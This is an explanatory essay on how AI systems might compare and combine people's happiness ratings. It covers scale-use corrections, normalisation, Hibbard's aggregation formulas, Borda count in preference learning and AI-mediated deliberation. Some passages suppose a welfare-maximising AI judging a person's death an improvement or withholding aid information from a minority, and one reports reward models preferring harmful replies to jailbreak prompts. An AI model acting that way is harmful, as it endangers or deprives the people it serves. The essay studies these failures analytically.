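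Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict what they do. They used surveys that followed people for decades in Britain, Germany and Australia, with a combined sample of about 700,000. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the study compared these ratings with whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about people's income, work and family. The margin was often tiny, but for British job changes the rating explained 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the other facts.

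The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a fall from 7 to 6 raised the chance of leaving by roughly as much as a fall from 5 to 4. This makes it hard to believe that people pick their numbers arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that the steps are equal in feeling, because the chance that someone leaves a job may not rise evenly with how much they dislike it. The main analyses also compared each person with their own average, so they support the claim that the daughter is less satisfied when she says 5 than when she says 7, but don't show whether her 7 matches her father's.

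In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ask how uneven the steps really are, using a measure that is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when one step spans the whole scale. With three answers, the measure is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. Both recodings in the example (1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 2.5) score one third.

The researchers then estimated this number for 1,268 people in Britain in four ways. They told half the participants to treat the life-satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with everyone else's. They had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and later give it in feet and inches, and did the same with weight. Finally, they let people draw the steps themselves using sliders, and 42% of those people said that their steps were equal. The four estimates ran from 0.105 to 0.151, although the methods disagreed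 about *which* steps were bigger. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat anything from 0.3 upwards as implausible, which would exclude both recodings. (The two towns are exactly tied, though, so even 1, 2, 3.1 puts the divided town ahead.)

In a reanalysis of the well-being research published in leading economics journals, about 20% of the results changed direction under some plausible recoding, and about 60% did when any recoding was allowed. This is considerably less pessimistic than Bond and Lang's conclusion. But the relative size of effects depended heavily on the coding. The income needed to make up for being unemployed could vary by a factor of ten under plausible recodings. This is a problem for a system that has to weigh the daughter's gain against her father's loss, because it needs to know the size of each change as well as its direction.

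These findings are also about averages. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes experiments comparing people's direct ratings of a feeling with a more carefully constructed indirect scale. For pleasure, the correlation between the two averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.43 to 0.92 across participants. Treating the steps as equal may therefore be fine for a whole country but quite wrong for an individual such as the father.

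### Correcting for how people use the scale

Even if each person's steps were equal, people could use different parts of the scale. Bond and Lang point out that with only three answers, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, and a further assumption about how happiness is distributed, they could test whether groups report their happiness in the same way. They rejected the hypothesis that groups do so in every case they tested.

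Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to measure these differences and remove them. They asked Americans recruited online to rate their well-being on sliders from 0 to 100 and to answer 18 *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Half were visual, such as "How dark is this circle?" The rest asked people to rate described situations, such as having a particular memory problem. If one person rates a circle 70 and another rates it 50, they are probably using the slider differently. After strict quality checks, the researchers kept answers from 3,358 people.

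They found that one person's ratings were roughly a straight-line function of another's, so two numbers can describe how someone uses the scale: a *shifter* for how high their answers generally are, and a *stretcher* for how spread out they are. Suppose the average person rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and the father rates them 40, 50 and 60. His answers are half as far from 50 as the average person's, so the correction doubles that distance. If he then says that his life satisfaction would fall from 55 to 45, the corrected fall is from 60 to 40. His daughter uses the scale like the average person and expects to rise from 50 to 65. Her gain of 15 outweighs his uncorrected loss of 10, but not his corrected loss of 20.

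People who gave higher ratings to the shapes also tended to rate their own lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. For the described situations it was 0.39, perhaps because those questions are closer to questions about well-being, or because people filled in missing details from their own lives and so weren't all rating the same thing. The stretcher seems to be a fairly stable habit, since nearly 90% of the variation in it persisted when people answered again about seven weeks later, compared with about 55% for the shifter.

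As a check, the researchers compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in feet and inches. The correction raised the agreement from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. For weight, it raised the agreement from 0.40 to 0.91. These results are impressive, even though some of the improvement must come from removing random error in the answers, which the method also does.

Correcting the data barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and things like income and marriage, though the correction mattered more for anxiety. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) calls these modest effects good news for well-being research if they hold generally, and asks whether they hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys.

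For a system that advises families, the main limitation is that 18 questions aren't enough to correct one person's answers, so the father would have to look at many more circles. Benjamin and colleagues show that individual estimates based on so few questions are biased and noisy, so they correct averages and other statistics for groups. A shift and a stretch also can't describe people who use only a few favourite numbers on the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this, and that this habit has led researchers to underestimate how much money adds to life satisfaction.

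Robbins would object more fundamentally that the researchers can show the father and daughter the same circle but can't give them the same joy to rate. The method has to assume that people report their feelings the way they report shades of grey. That assumption seems reasonable, and it makes rough comparisons between groups much more believable than they were in 1932. Benjamin and colleagues caution that a common scale is still not enough for comparing welfare, because the survey question may not capture what matters and the scale may need a further transformation before anyone adds the numbers.

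### One person, one vote

In the design Hibbard describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), the machine learns a model of each person, asks the simulated person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and averages everyone's ratings. Hibbard accepts that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's values, but he thinks we have to find some way to do it, because a machine that couldn't combine them could serve only one person, who would become a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 to the total. He also expects averaging to smooth out inconsistencies in individual people's ratings. This works for random inconsistencies, but it doesn't correct the ratings of a whole group of people who habitually avoid the ends of the scale.

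The comparison with voting slightly overstates how equal people's influence is under Hibbard's method. Every ballot counts the same however reserved the voter is, but Hibbard caps the ratings without requiring anyone to use the whole range. If the father's ratings always stay between 0.4 and 0.6, he can change the total by at most 0.2, while someone who uses the full range can change it by 1.

The natural fix is *normalisation*, which means rescaling each person's ratings before adding them. One version rescales them so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Suppose the daughter (A) and her father (B) give new ratings out of ten to three plans. She could stay at the tax office (X), open the bakery full-time (Y) or open it part-time (Z). A rates these 2, 9 and 7, and B rates them 8, 6 and 7. The raw totals are 10, 15 and 14, so Y wins.

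After stretching, A's ratings become 0, 1 and 0.71, and B's become 1, 0 and 0.5. Now Z wins with 1.21, and X and Y get 1 each. B's ratings covered only two points and A's covered seven, so stretching makes each of B's points worth three and a half of A's.

Then somebody suggests a fourth plan, W, in which the daughter borrows against her father's house to open a chain of bakeries. A rates it 2 and B rates it 0. Neither of them wants it, but it changes B's stretched ratings, because his range now runs from 0 to 8 instead of from 6 to 8. His rating of Y rises from 0 to 0.75 and his rating of Z from 0.5 to 0.88. A's ratings stay the same. The stretched totals are now 1.75 for Y and 1.59 for Z, so the full-time bakery wins.

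Adding a plan that nobody would choose has therefore changed the choice between the other two, although neither person has changed their mind about either of them. A designer who prefers Y could exploit this by adding an option that is dreadful for the father, which makes his mild preference for Z count for less. It can also happen by accident, since a more capable system will think of more options, and some will be terrible for somebody. With Hibbard's cap alone, Y beats Z by 1.5 to 1.4 whether or not W is on the list, but then reserved people lose influence.

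### Equal variance instead of equal range

Another way to normalise uses the variance, the average squared distance of a person's ratings from their mean. The system subtracts each person's mean and divides by the square root of their variance, so everyone's ratings are equally spread out. This accounts for every option, not just the best and worst. Under range normalisation, someone who gives half of ten plans a 1 and half a 0 has about twice the spread of someone who gives one plan a 1, one a 0 and the rest 0.5. Variance normalisation removes the advantage this gives the first person.

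It doesn't solve the problem with W, as the totals show.

| Plan | Raw total | Equal range, without W | Equal range, with W | Equal variance, without W | Equal variance, with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: tax office | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Y: full-time bakery | 15 | 1.00 | 1.75 | −0.21 | 1.54 |
| Z: part-time bakery | 14 | 1.21 | 1.59 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| W: chain of bakeries | 2 | – | 0.00 | – | −2.66 |

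A single bad option matters less on a long list. If there were twenty slight variants each of X, Y and Z but only one W, the system would still choose Z under equal variance and Y under equal range. If there were also twenty variants of W, it would choose Y under equal variance too. The result then depends on whether the system counts opening four shops and opening five as one plan or two, even though that doesn't affect how happy anybody would be.

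Both methods also assume that people don't differ in how strongly they feel, which is the difference an interpersonal comparison is meant to detect. The father may have rated the three plans 8, 6 and 7 because he avoids extreme numbers, in which case stretching his ratings corrects a habit. Or he may not mind much which plan is chosen, in which case stretching them turns a mild preference into a strong one. His ratings of the plans look the same either way. Benjamin and colleagues make this objection to standardising each person's survey answers, which is what variance normalisation does, so they use separate questions about things like circles.

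Normalisation is easier to defend as a way of giving people equal influence than as a way of measuring their happiness. Elections give everyone one vote regardless of how much they care, and a designer might sensibly give people equal influence when there is no good evidence about who has more at stake. But the system shouldn't then tell the father that his daughter's gain is bigger than his loss, because it hasn't measured either. The designer could also fix the ends of each person's scale before anyone proposes a plan, for example at the best and worst years the person can remember. Adding W would then not affect the choice between Y and Z. But the father's worst year may have been far worse than his daughter's, and treating the two as equal is another interpersonal comparison.

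## Choosing a rule for people whose happiness conflicts

Even if a system could put everyone's happiness on one scale, it would still need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's values into one ranking or choice. Hibbard changed his mind between 2002 and 2014 about which rule to use, and his reasons show flaws in several obvious ones.

### Three futures and three rules

In 2002 Hibbard rejected average happiness without naming a rule to replace it. He also said, on a slide for his talk *What is This Thing Called Love?*, that the machine should leave people alone when they wished.

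By 2005 Hibbard had chosen a definite rule, to make the least happy people as happy as possible. This is *maximin*, which picks the outcome in which the worst-off person does best. He took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance". Rawls thought they would want wealth distributed so that the worst-off do as well as possible. Hibbard added that we are all already behind a kind of veil, because nobody knows what life will be like once machines are far more intelligent than people.

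In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard compares three formulas for combining people's ratings of a future, which range from 0 to 1. The first takes the average rating. The second takes the lowest, and maximizing it is called maximin. He settles on a compromise, the average of *f*(*u*), where *u* is a person's rating and *f* is a curve that always rises but gets flatter. A gain then counts for more when it goes to someone with a low rating. If *f* is the square root, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 increases *f*(*u*) by 0.13, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases *f*(*u*) by only 0.05. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation. He considers pure maximin politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their worst-off members.

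Suppose the daughter plans to open the bakery with a friend. They could open full-time now (P), open part-time while she keeps helping to pay her father's mortgage (Q), or wait until he has paid it off (R).

| Future | Daughter | Friend | Father | Average | Lowest | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: full-time now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.633** | 0.1 | 0.738 |
| Q: part-time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.5 | **0.752** |
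| R: wait | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | **0.55** | 0.742 |

Each rule gives a different answer, although everyone agrees on all nine ratings. Hibbard also doesn't say which curve his compromise should use. The square root raises each rating to the power 0.5. With a power of 0.7 instead, P would beat Q by 0.686 to 0.671.

A designer may use the curve to put unhappy people first, to correct a scale on which the lower steps are really bigger than the upper ones, or both. Researchers don't know exactly how uneven the steps are, so the designer can't easily say how much priority the father is getting.

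### Counting the dead

Suppose the father dies in P. If the system drops him from the calculation, the average rises from 0.63 to 0.9, so his death looks like an improvement. To avoid this, Hibbard keeps counting the dead, with a rating of 0. The father's death then lowers the average from 0.63 to 0.6.

This removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but it doesn't protect them very well. The father adds only 0.1 to the total while he is alive. If his death somehow raised the other two from 0.9 to 0.96, the average would rise from 0.633 to 0.64, and the system would rank his death as the better outcome. Averaging the square roots protects him much better, because even if the other two had perfect lives, the average would be only 0.667 without him, compared with 0.738 while he is alive.

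Hibbard considered another policy, under which the system would remove people from its calculations only after they had died, and never in its forecasts. It would then have no reason to plan anybody's death. He rejected this policy because the system would be changing its goal in a way its plans didn't account for.

Counting the dead as 0 works badly with maximin, because once one dead person is on the list, the lowest rating is 0 in every future and no plan is better than any other. In 2005 Hibbard proposed both maximin and counting the dead at the unhappiest value, but by 2014 he had noticed the problem. If the worst-off person is about to die, counting them at 0 or at their last rating can make it impossible for the system to improve anything. Dropping them, or counting them at a higher rating, can give the system a reason to let them die or even kill them. This was one reason he preferred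 the curve.

### One inconsolable person

Maximin can also fail while everyone is alive. Suppose the father is so depressed that he rates every possible future 0.1. If nobody else ever falls below that, the lowest rating is 0.1 whatever the system does. Maximin then gives the system no reason to prefer a future where the daughter and her friend are at 0.9 to one where they are also at 0.1.

Economists usually break ties under maximin with leximin, which compares the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Without a tie, leximin chooses the same option as maximin, so both would require an enormous effort that raised the father from 0.1 to 0.11 and left the other two at 0.12. Hibbard worried that inconsolable people could stop the machines from serving anyone else, but he hoped that a superintelligence could console everybody.

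The average and the average of square roots avoid this problem. Somebody who rates every future the same adds the same amount to every total, so their ratings don't affect the choice. The father's ratings give the system no reason to choose one future over another, though that may sound harsh.

### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

Economists have also approached the problem from the other end, by writing down conditions that a rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. Harsanyi, who defended interpersonal comparisons, published the best-known result in favour of adding people's utilities in 1955. His theorem has three conditions:

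- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking works in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference). The third condition means that the group's utility can depend only on the individual ones. A fifty-fifty gamble is worth exactly halfway between its two outcomes, both for each person and for the group, and only a weighted sum preserves these halfway points. If the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can't all be negative. A person's weight is guaranteed to be positive if the group must side with that person whenever everyone else is indifferent.

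This is a serious challenge to Hibbard's curve. Suppose the daughter and her friend can either have 0.5 each for certain or toss a coin, with the winner getting 1 and the loser 0.04. Each expects 0.52 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the average of the square roots is 0.6 after the toss, whoever wins, and 0.707 without it, so the system would overrule them both and choose the certain 0.5.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A rule that counted the daughter ten times as much as her father would meet all three conditions. The theorem also concerns the numbers that describe how people gamble, and these may not measure how happy they are. Hibbard's ratings come from people picturing a future and scoring it, so he could accept the theorem and deny that it applies to his ratings.

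Some people reject the second condition. If two patients need the same kidney, many would think it fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them. But if both patients have equal weight and would benefit equally, the weighted sum is the same either way. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and it seems a good one because people care about having had a fair chance.

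Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, covers rules that use only people's rankings. With at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
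- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting fails because every option can lose to another. Suppose the daughter ranks full-time first, part-time second and waiting third; her friend ranks part-time first, waiting second and full-time third; and her father ranks waiting first, full-time second and part-time third. Then two of the three prefer full-time to part-time, two prefer part-time to waiting, and two prefer waiting to full-time.

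Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a fair rule based on happiness scores on a common scale. Adding those scores ranks plans consistently, and the order of any two plans depends only on their own scores. But if the scores aren't comparable between people, a version of the impossibility returns, and normalising the scores doesn't remove it.

### When the number of people changes

All these rules become harder to apply when a plan affects who will exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to argue that high-stakes AI systems shouldn't have a utility function.

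Invented numbers can illustrate one of those theorems. Suppose a million people are at 90, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. Raising them all to 91 and adding a vast number of people at 1 doesn't seem worse, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. If there are enough new people, putting everyone at 2 seems at least as good, because nearly everybody gains and the result is equal. Putting everyone at 3 is better still. Together, these judgements imply that a vast population at 3 is better than a million people at 90. Yet many people also believe that the million very happy people are at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. These judgements are inconsistent, so anyone who holds them all has to give up at least one.

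Eckersley argues that even if a system learns its ranking of outcomes from people, a complete ranking still has to break one of the principles. The people who supervise the system will face the same conflict when they choose between pairs of outcomes.

He would rather let the system be uncertain. It could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, or be 70% sure that one is better than another. He proves that if the system leaves any of these comparisons open, it must leave at least two open, because certainty about every step in the chain but one would settle the last one.

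Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could ask for human supervision, choose at random, do nothing or look for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Asking people is the most attractive option when there is time. Doing nothing isn't neutral, since people will go on being born or not being born.

Hibbard's system counts only people who are alive when it makes its plan, so it gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. It updates this group as people are born and die. This avoids the chain of comparisons, but future people count only as far as living people care about them. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

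This matters a great deal for a machine with the power Hibbard had in mind, but it doesn't affect the father and daughter, because their choice doesn't bring anyone into existence.

### The rule inside ordinary preference learning

An AI system that learns from many people's preferences uses some aggregation rule to combine them, even if its designer never chose one. Companies that train language models on people's preferences usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one score to each reply. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this ranks the replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

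Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each reply gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. On average, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

If C weren't available, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. So the choice between A and B depends on a third reply that nobody ranks first, which violates one of Arrow's conditions. The majority can also get A chosen by falsely claiming to rank the replies A, C, B, which gives A 1.2, C 1.0 and B 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

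B may still be the better choice if the 60% like B almost as much as A and the 40% can't stand A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count tends to favour compromises that most people find acceptable. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any reply any score, so real training only approximates Borda count. Small decisions about cleaning the data can also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both B and C, so this step changes the winner from B to A.

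Even the number of paraphrases can change which answer wins under Borda count. If A and B are equally common among the replies used for comparison, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of them. A language model that produces many versions of C can therefore help B win without anybody changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues say this sensitivity to near-duplicates arises especially naturally with language models, which often give the same answer in different words.

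### When the average and the votes disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same probability distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ greatly when a minority has much more at stake on one option.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility each when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 each. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out. Training on those comparisons would teach the chatbot not to mention the grant, even though some students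 need the money.

Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's position in that person's ranking, so it tends to shrink extreme gains and losses. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise can be an advantage.

Researchers have proposed estimating a range of scores for each reply as well as an average, so that a designer can see where people disagree. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded avoiding harm. An ordinary model trained on both preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of tests with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to misbehave. One of the researchers' models preferred it in 13.4% of those tests when replies were judged by the low end of their estimated range.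 Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The data combined two goals rather than the views of two groups of people, so the test shows that the method can find hidden disagreement, but not that it can settle disagreement fairly.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the happiness they could have had.

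Some loss is unavoidable when people give only one comparison each. With β for how consistently people pick what they prefer, and utilities between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. The loss *grows* as people become more consistent. A very consistent person always picks the option they prefer, so their choices no longer show whether they prefer it a little or a lot.

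The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always votes for the special option, while the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. The votes split evenly in every contest, so a system can't identify the special option from one vote per person, even though that option's average utility is about two and a half times as high as that of any other.

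Borda count can do worse than this minimum, and for very consistent people its worst case is at least about twice as bad. In real training, developers keep the new model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β, and that it has no upper limit if the way developers choose pairs for comparison is unfavourable enough.

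*Nash learning* does better. It looks for a mixture of replies that no permitted alternative would beat on average in a head-to-head vote, and its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. But this guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning always picks A. If the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, A averages only 0.6. B averages 0.94, so Borda count happens to make the better choice here.

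### Groups, and training for the worst-off

A rule that works well on average can also serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per person but can give different replies to people in different groups. It aims to serve every group nearly as well as the best single mixture of replies for that group would, even when the groups overlap.

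Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate the comparisons. They looked at six groups, including everyone together and groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone, raised the overall average but left the worst-served group worse off than a random choice would have. They chose the groups partly by judgement, after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups.

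Giving each person a different reply removes many disagreements about replies. A chatbot can tell only low-income students about grants, just as one person can drink a dark roast while another drinks a light one. But different replies don't help when people have to live with the same outcome. The daughter can't open the bakery full-time, as she wants, and also stay at the tax office, as her father wants.

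Maximin training is meant to protect the worst-off group within a single model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training neglects minorities because it fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. In one of the paper's experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained in the usual way wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

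One method groups people by the pattern of their choices, fits a separate reward function to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups and rewards stop changing. It then trains the model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest. A group's size doesn't matter, so a minority that wants short reviews counts as much as the majority.

Maximin has the same problems with groups as it does with individuals. A group that no reply can satisfy could dominate the training. Comparing the groups' rewards also assumes that they are on the same scale, which their choices can't establish. And a group can do well on average while one of its members does terribly. *MPO* (2025) also reports that balancing competing goals can make training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

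A designer can also choose a rule between the average and maximin, much as Hibbard did. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to spend a limited budget for collecting feedback. Aiming for the highest average can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's. The paper proposes giving some people more weight, which helps if the designer already knows who needs it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists protecting minorities as unsolved, partly because a model that adapts to each group may become unstable or easier to manipulate.

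### Majorities and hostile preferences

Some people are happier when others suffer. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone rates their life 0.7. If the town takes away the rights of ten people, the other 90 people's ratings rise to 0.8 and the ten people's ratings fall to 0.1. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.73, so a system that maximises the average rating would help take away those rights.

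Hibbard's curve makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. With square roots, the two situations are nearly tied at 0.837. If the minority had five members instead of ten, oppression would score higher, at 0.866 to 0.837. So the curve protects a minority less as it gets smaller, though the smallest minorities probably need protection most.

In 2005 Hibbard argued that maximin would prevent this tyranny of the majority. In the town it does, because ending equal rights would lower the lowest rating from 0.7 to 0.1. But suppose one bigot is so upset by equal rights that he rates his life 0.05 while they are in force. The lowest rating is then 0.05 with equal rights and 0.1 without them, so maximin ranks oppression above equality, even if his rating is honest.

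One answer is to leave out hostile preferences. Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This seems right for the bigot, since his distress at other people's rights is no reason to take those rights away. But to apply the rule, a system would have to work out why people feel as they do. The daughter's father may rate the bakery low partly because he'd lose her help with the mortgage and partly because he'd resent being proved wrong. His rating doesn't separate the two reasons, and he may not be able to either.

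A system can reduce these conflicts by asking people only about their own lives. In 2005 Hibbard wanted to measure life satisfaction, but by 2014 he was asking people to rate whole futures, which gives them more opportunity to vote on how others should live. Even with the narrower question, a bigot could still be dissatisfied with his own life because his neighbours have rights.

The designer could instead forbid the system to take away anyone's basic liberties, however much happiness doing so would produce. Rawls put equal liberties ahead of helping the worst-off. Hibbard describes this principle but doesn't build it into his formula. He distrusts written rules and thinks the general population is arguably more trustworthy. He also admits that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery survived for decades under the American constitution.

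Those examples count against relying on either majorities or written rights alone. Still, limiting what the system may *do* has one clear advantage over filtering what people may *want*, because nobody has to prove the bigot's motives before protecting his neighbours. Such a limit wouldn't settle how much the father's resentment should count against the bakery, since nobody's basic liberties depend on his approval.

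## Resolving conflicts through discussion, real or simulated

A rule for combining happiness scores can only choose among the options somebody has listed. When the father and daughter talk, one of them may mention that the mortgage has only two years left, or that her friend could do the early baking for a while, which gives them a new option. Talking can also change what each of them wants. An AI system could help people have such discussions, or model the people and simulate the discussion without them.

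### Why not just add up what people say they want?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even if somebody discovered the true theory of morality, building it into a powerful machine wouldn't be good enough. He follows Rawls in thinking that reasonable people will go on holding different beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument won't persuade all of them. From the point of view of those who still disagreed, the machine would be imposing somebody else's values. Gabriel therefore wants designers to look for principles that people with different values can all accept as fair.

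People can accept the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. The father and daughter might agree that nobody should borrow against someone else's house without asking, the father because he owns the house and the daughter because she thinks debts should be voluntary. Gabriel thinks the most promising global example is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he admits that the most widely accepted rights, like protection from violence, rule out some actions and give little guidance about the rest. The daughter couldn't use them to decide whether to open a bakery. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness, but a lot of disagreement about what those principles meant.

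Gabriel also considers the veil of ignorance, which in his version hides people's moral beliefs as well as their place in society. If the father and daughter didn't know which of them they would be, or whether they would believe in filial duty, they might agree that adult children may choose their own jobs but must give a year's notice before ending payments a parent relies on. However, somebody has to imagine this agreement for them, and may imagine it wrongly. Alternatively, people could discuss principles in public and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this can make the result legitimate, because people have actually endorsed it.

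In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to adding up preferences. When people say what they prefer, they may mean what would be good for them, or what they think is right all things considered. Suppose the family rates a move from the tax office to the bakery, and three aunts join in. The aunts have nothing at stake, but they believe daughters should support their parents.

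| Person | Effect on own life | Moral disapproval | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Father | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Three aunts, together | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | +3 | −8 | −5 |

The bakery is ahead by 3 points when the system counts only the effects on people's own lives. It is behind by 5 when the system goes by what people say, because the system then counts one moral argument four times. The argument's weight should depend on whether it is sound, not on how many aunts believe it.

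In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers reasonably estimates how much they would enjoy it, but doesn't show that a company should offer it. One might give copyright holders a veto over that decision. Similarly, most people who rate replies for harmfulness may miss an antisemitic trope, so a company may do better to give more weight to the people the trope would harm.

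Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people they affect have negotiated. An assistant working for the daughter would help her plan the bakery but not forge her father's signature on a loan. People can skip the negotiation when a system hardly affects anyone but the user, but the mortgage affects both the father and the daughter, so they still need a way to decide.

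### Discussions weigh people too

In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry about how their health system allocated kidneys for transplant. The system considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect, and critics asked whether this was unfair to older people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the public consultations that followed, which took 20 years and ended with a new formula that weighs ten variables. People still used a formula to settle the question, but only after debating what it should be.

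A family discussion also gives some people's views more weight than others', though nobody writes the weights down. A confident speaker gets more than a shy one, and an aunt who wasn't invited gets none. Requiring everyone to agree gives each person a veto, which favours whatever will happen if the talks fail. If the daughter has to stay at the tax office until they agree, the father can get his way by refusing for long enough, but if she is free to leave without an agreement, he has a reason to bargain.

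Gabriel accepts part of this reply, since he says that voting on principles may bring back the paradoxes of social choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some uses of aggregation. They want people to choose an aggregation rule because it serves their aims in a particular case, and not to mistake its output for what is right.

Discussion requires people to give reasons. The father's low rating of the bakery doesn't show why he objects to it, but in a discussion he has to say what bothers him, and he can hardly expect "I'd hate you to be right" to count for much. He may talk about the mortgage when his real concern is his pride, but then the daughter can offer to keep paying the mortgage and see whether he still objects.

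### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to write statements that people who disagree can all endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

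Usually five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and, typically, some reasons. One language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The people then rank the most successful drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and people vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes.

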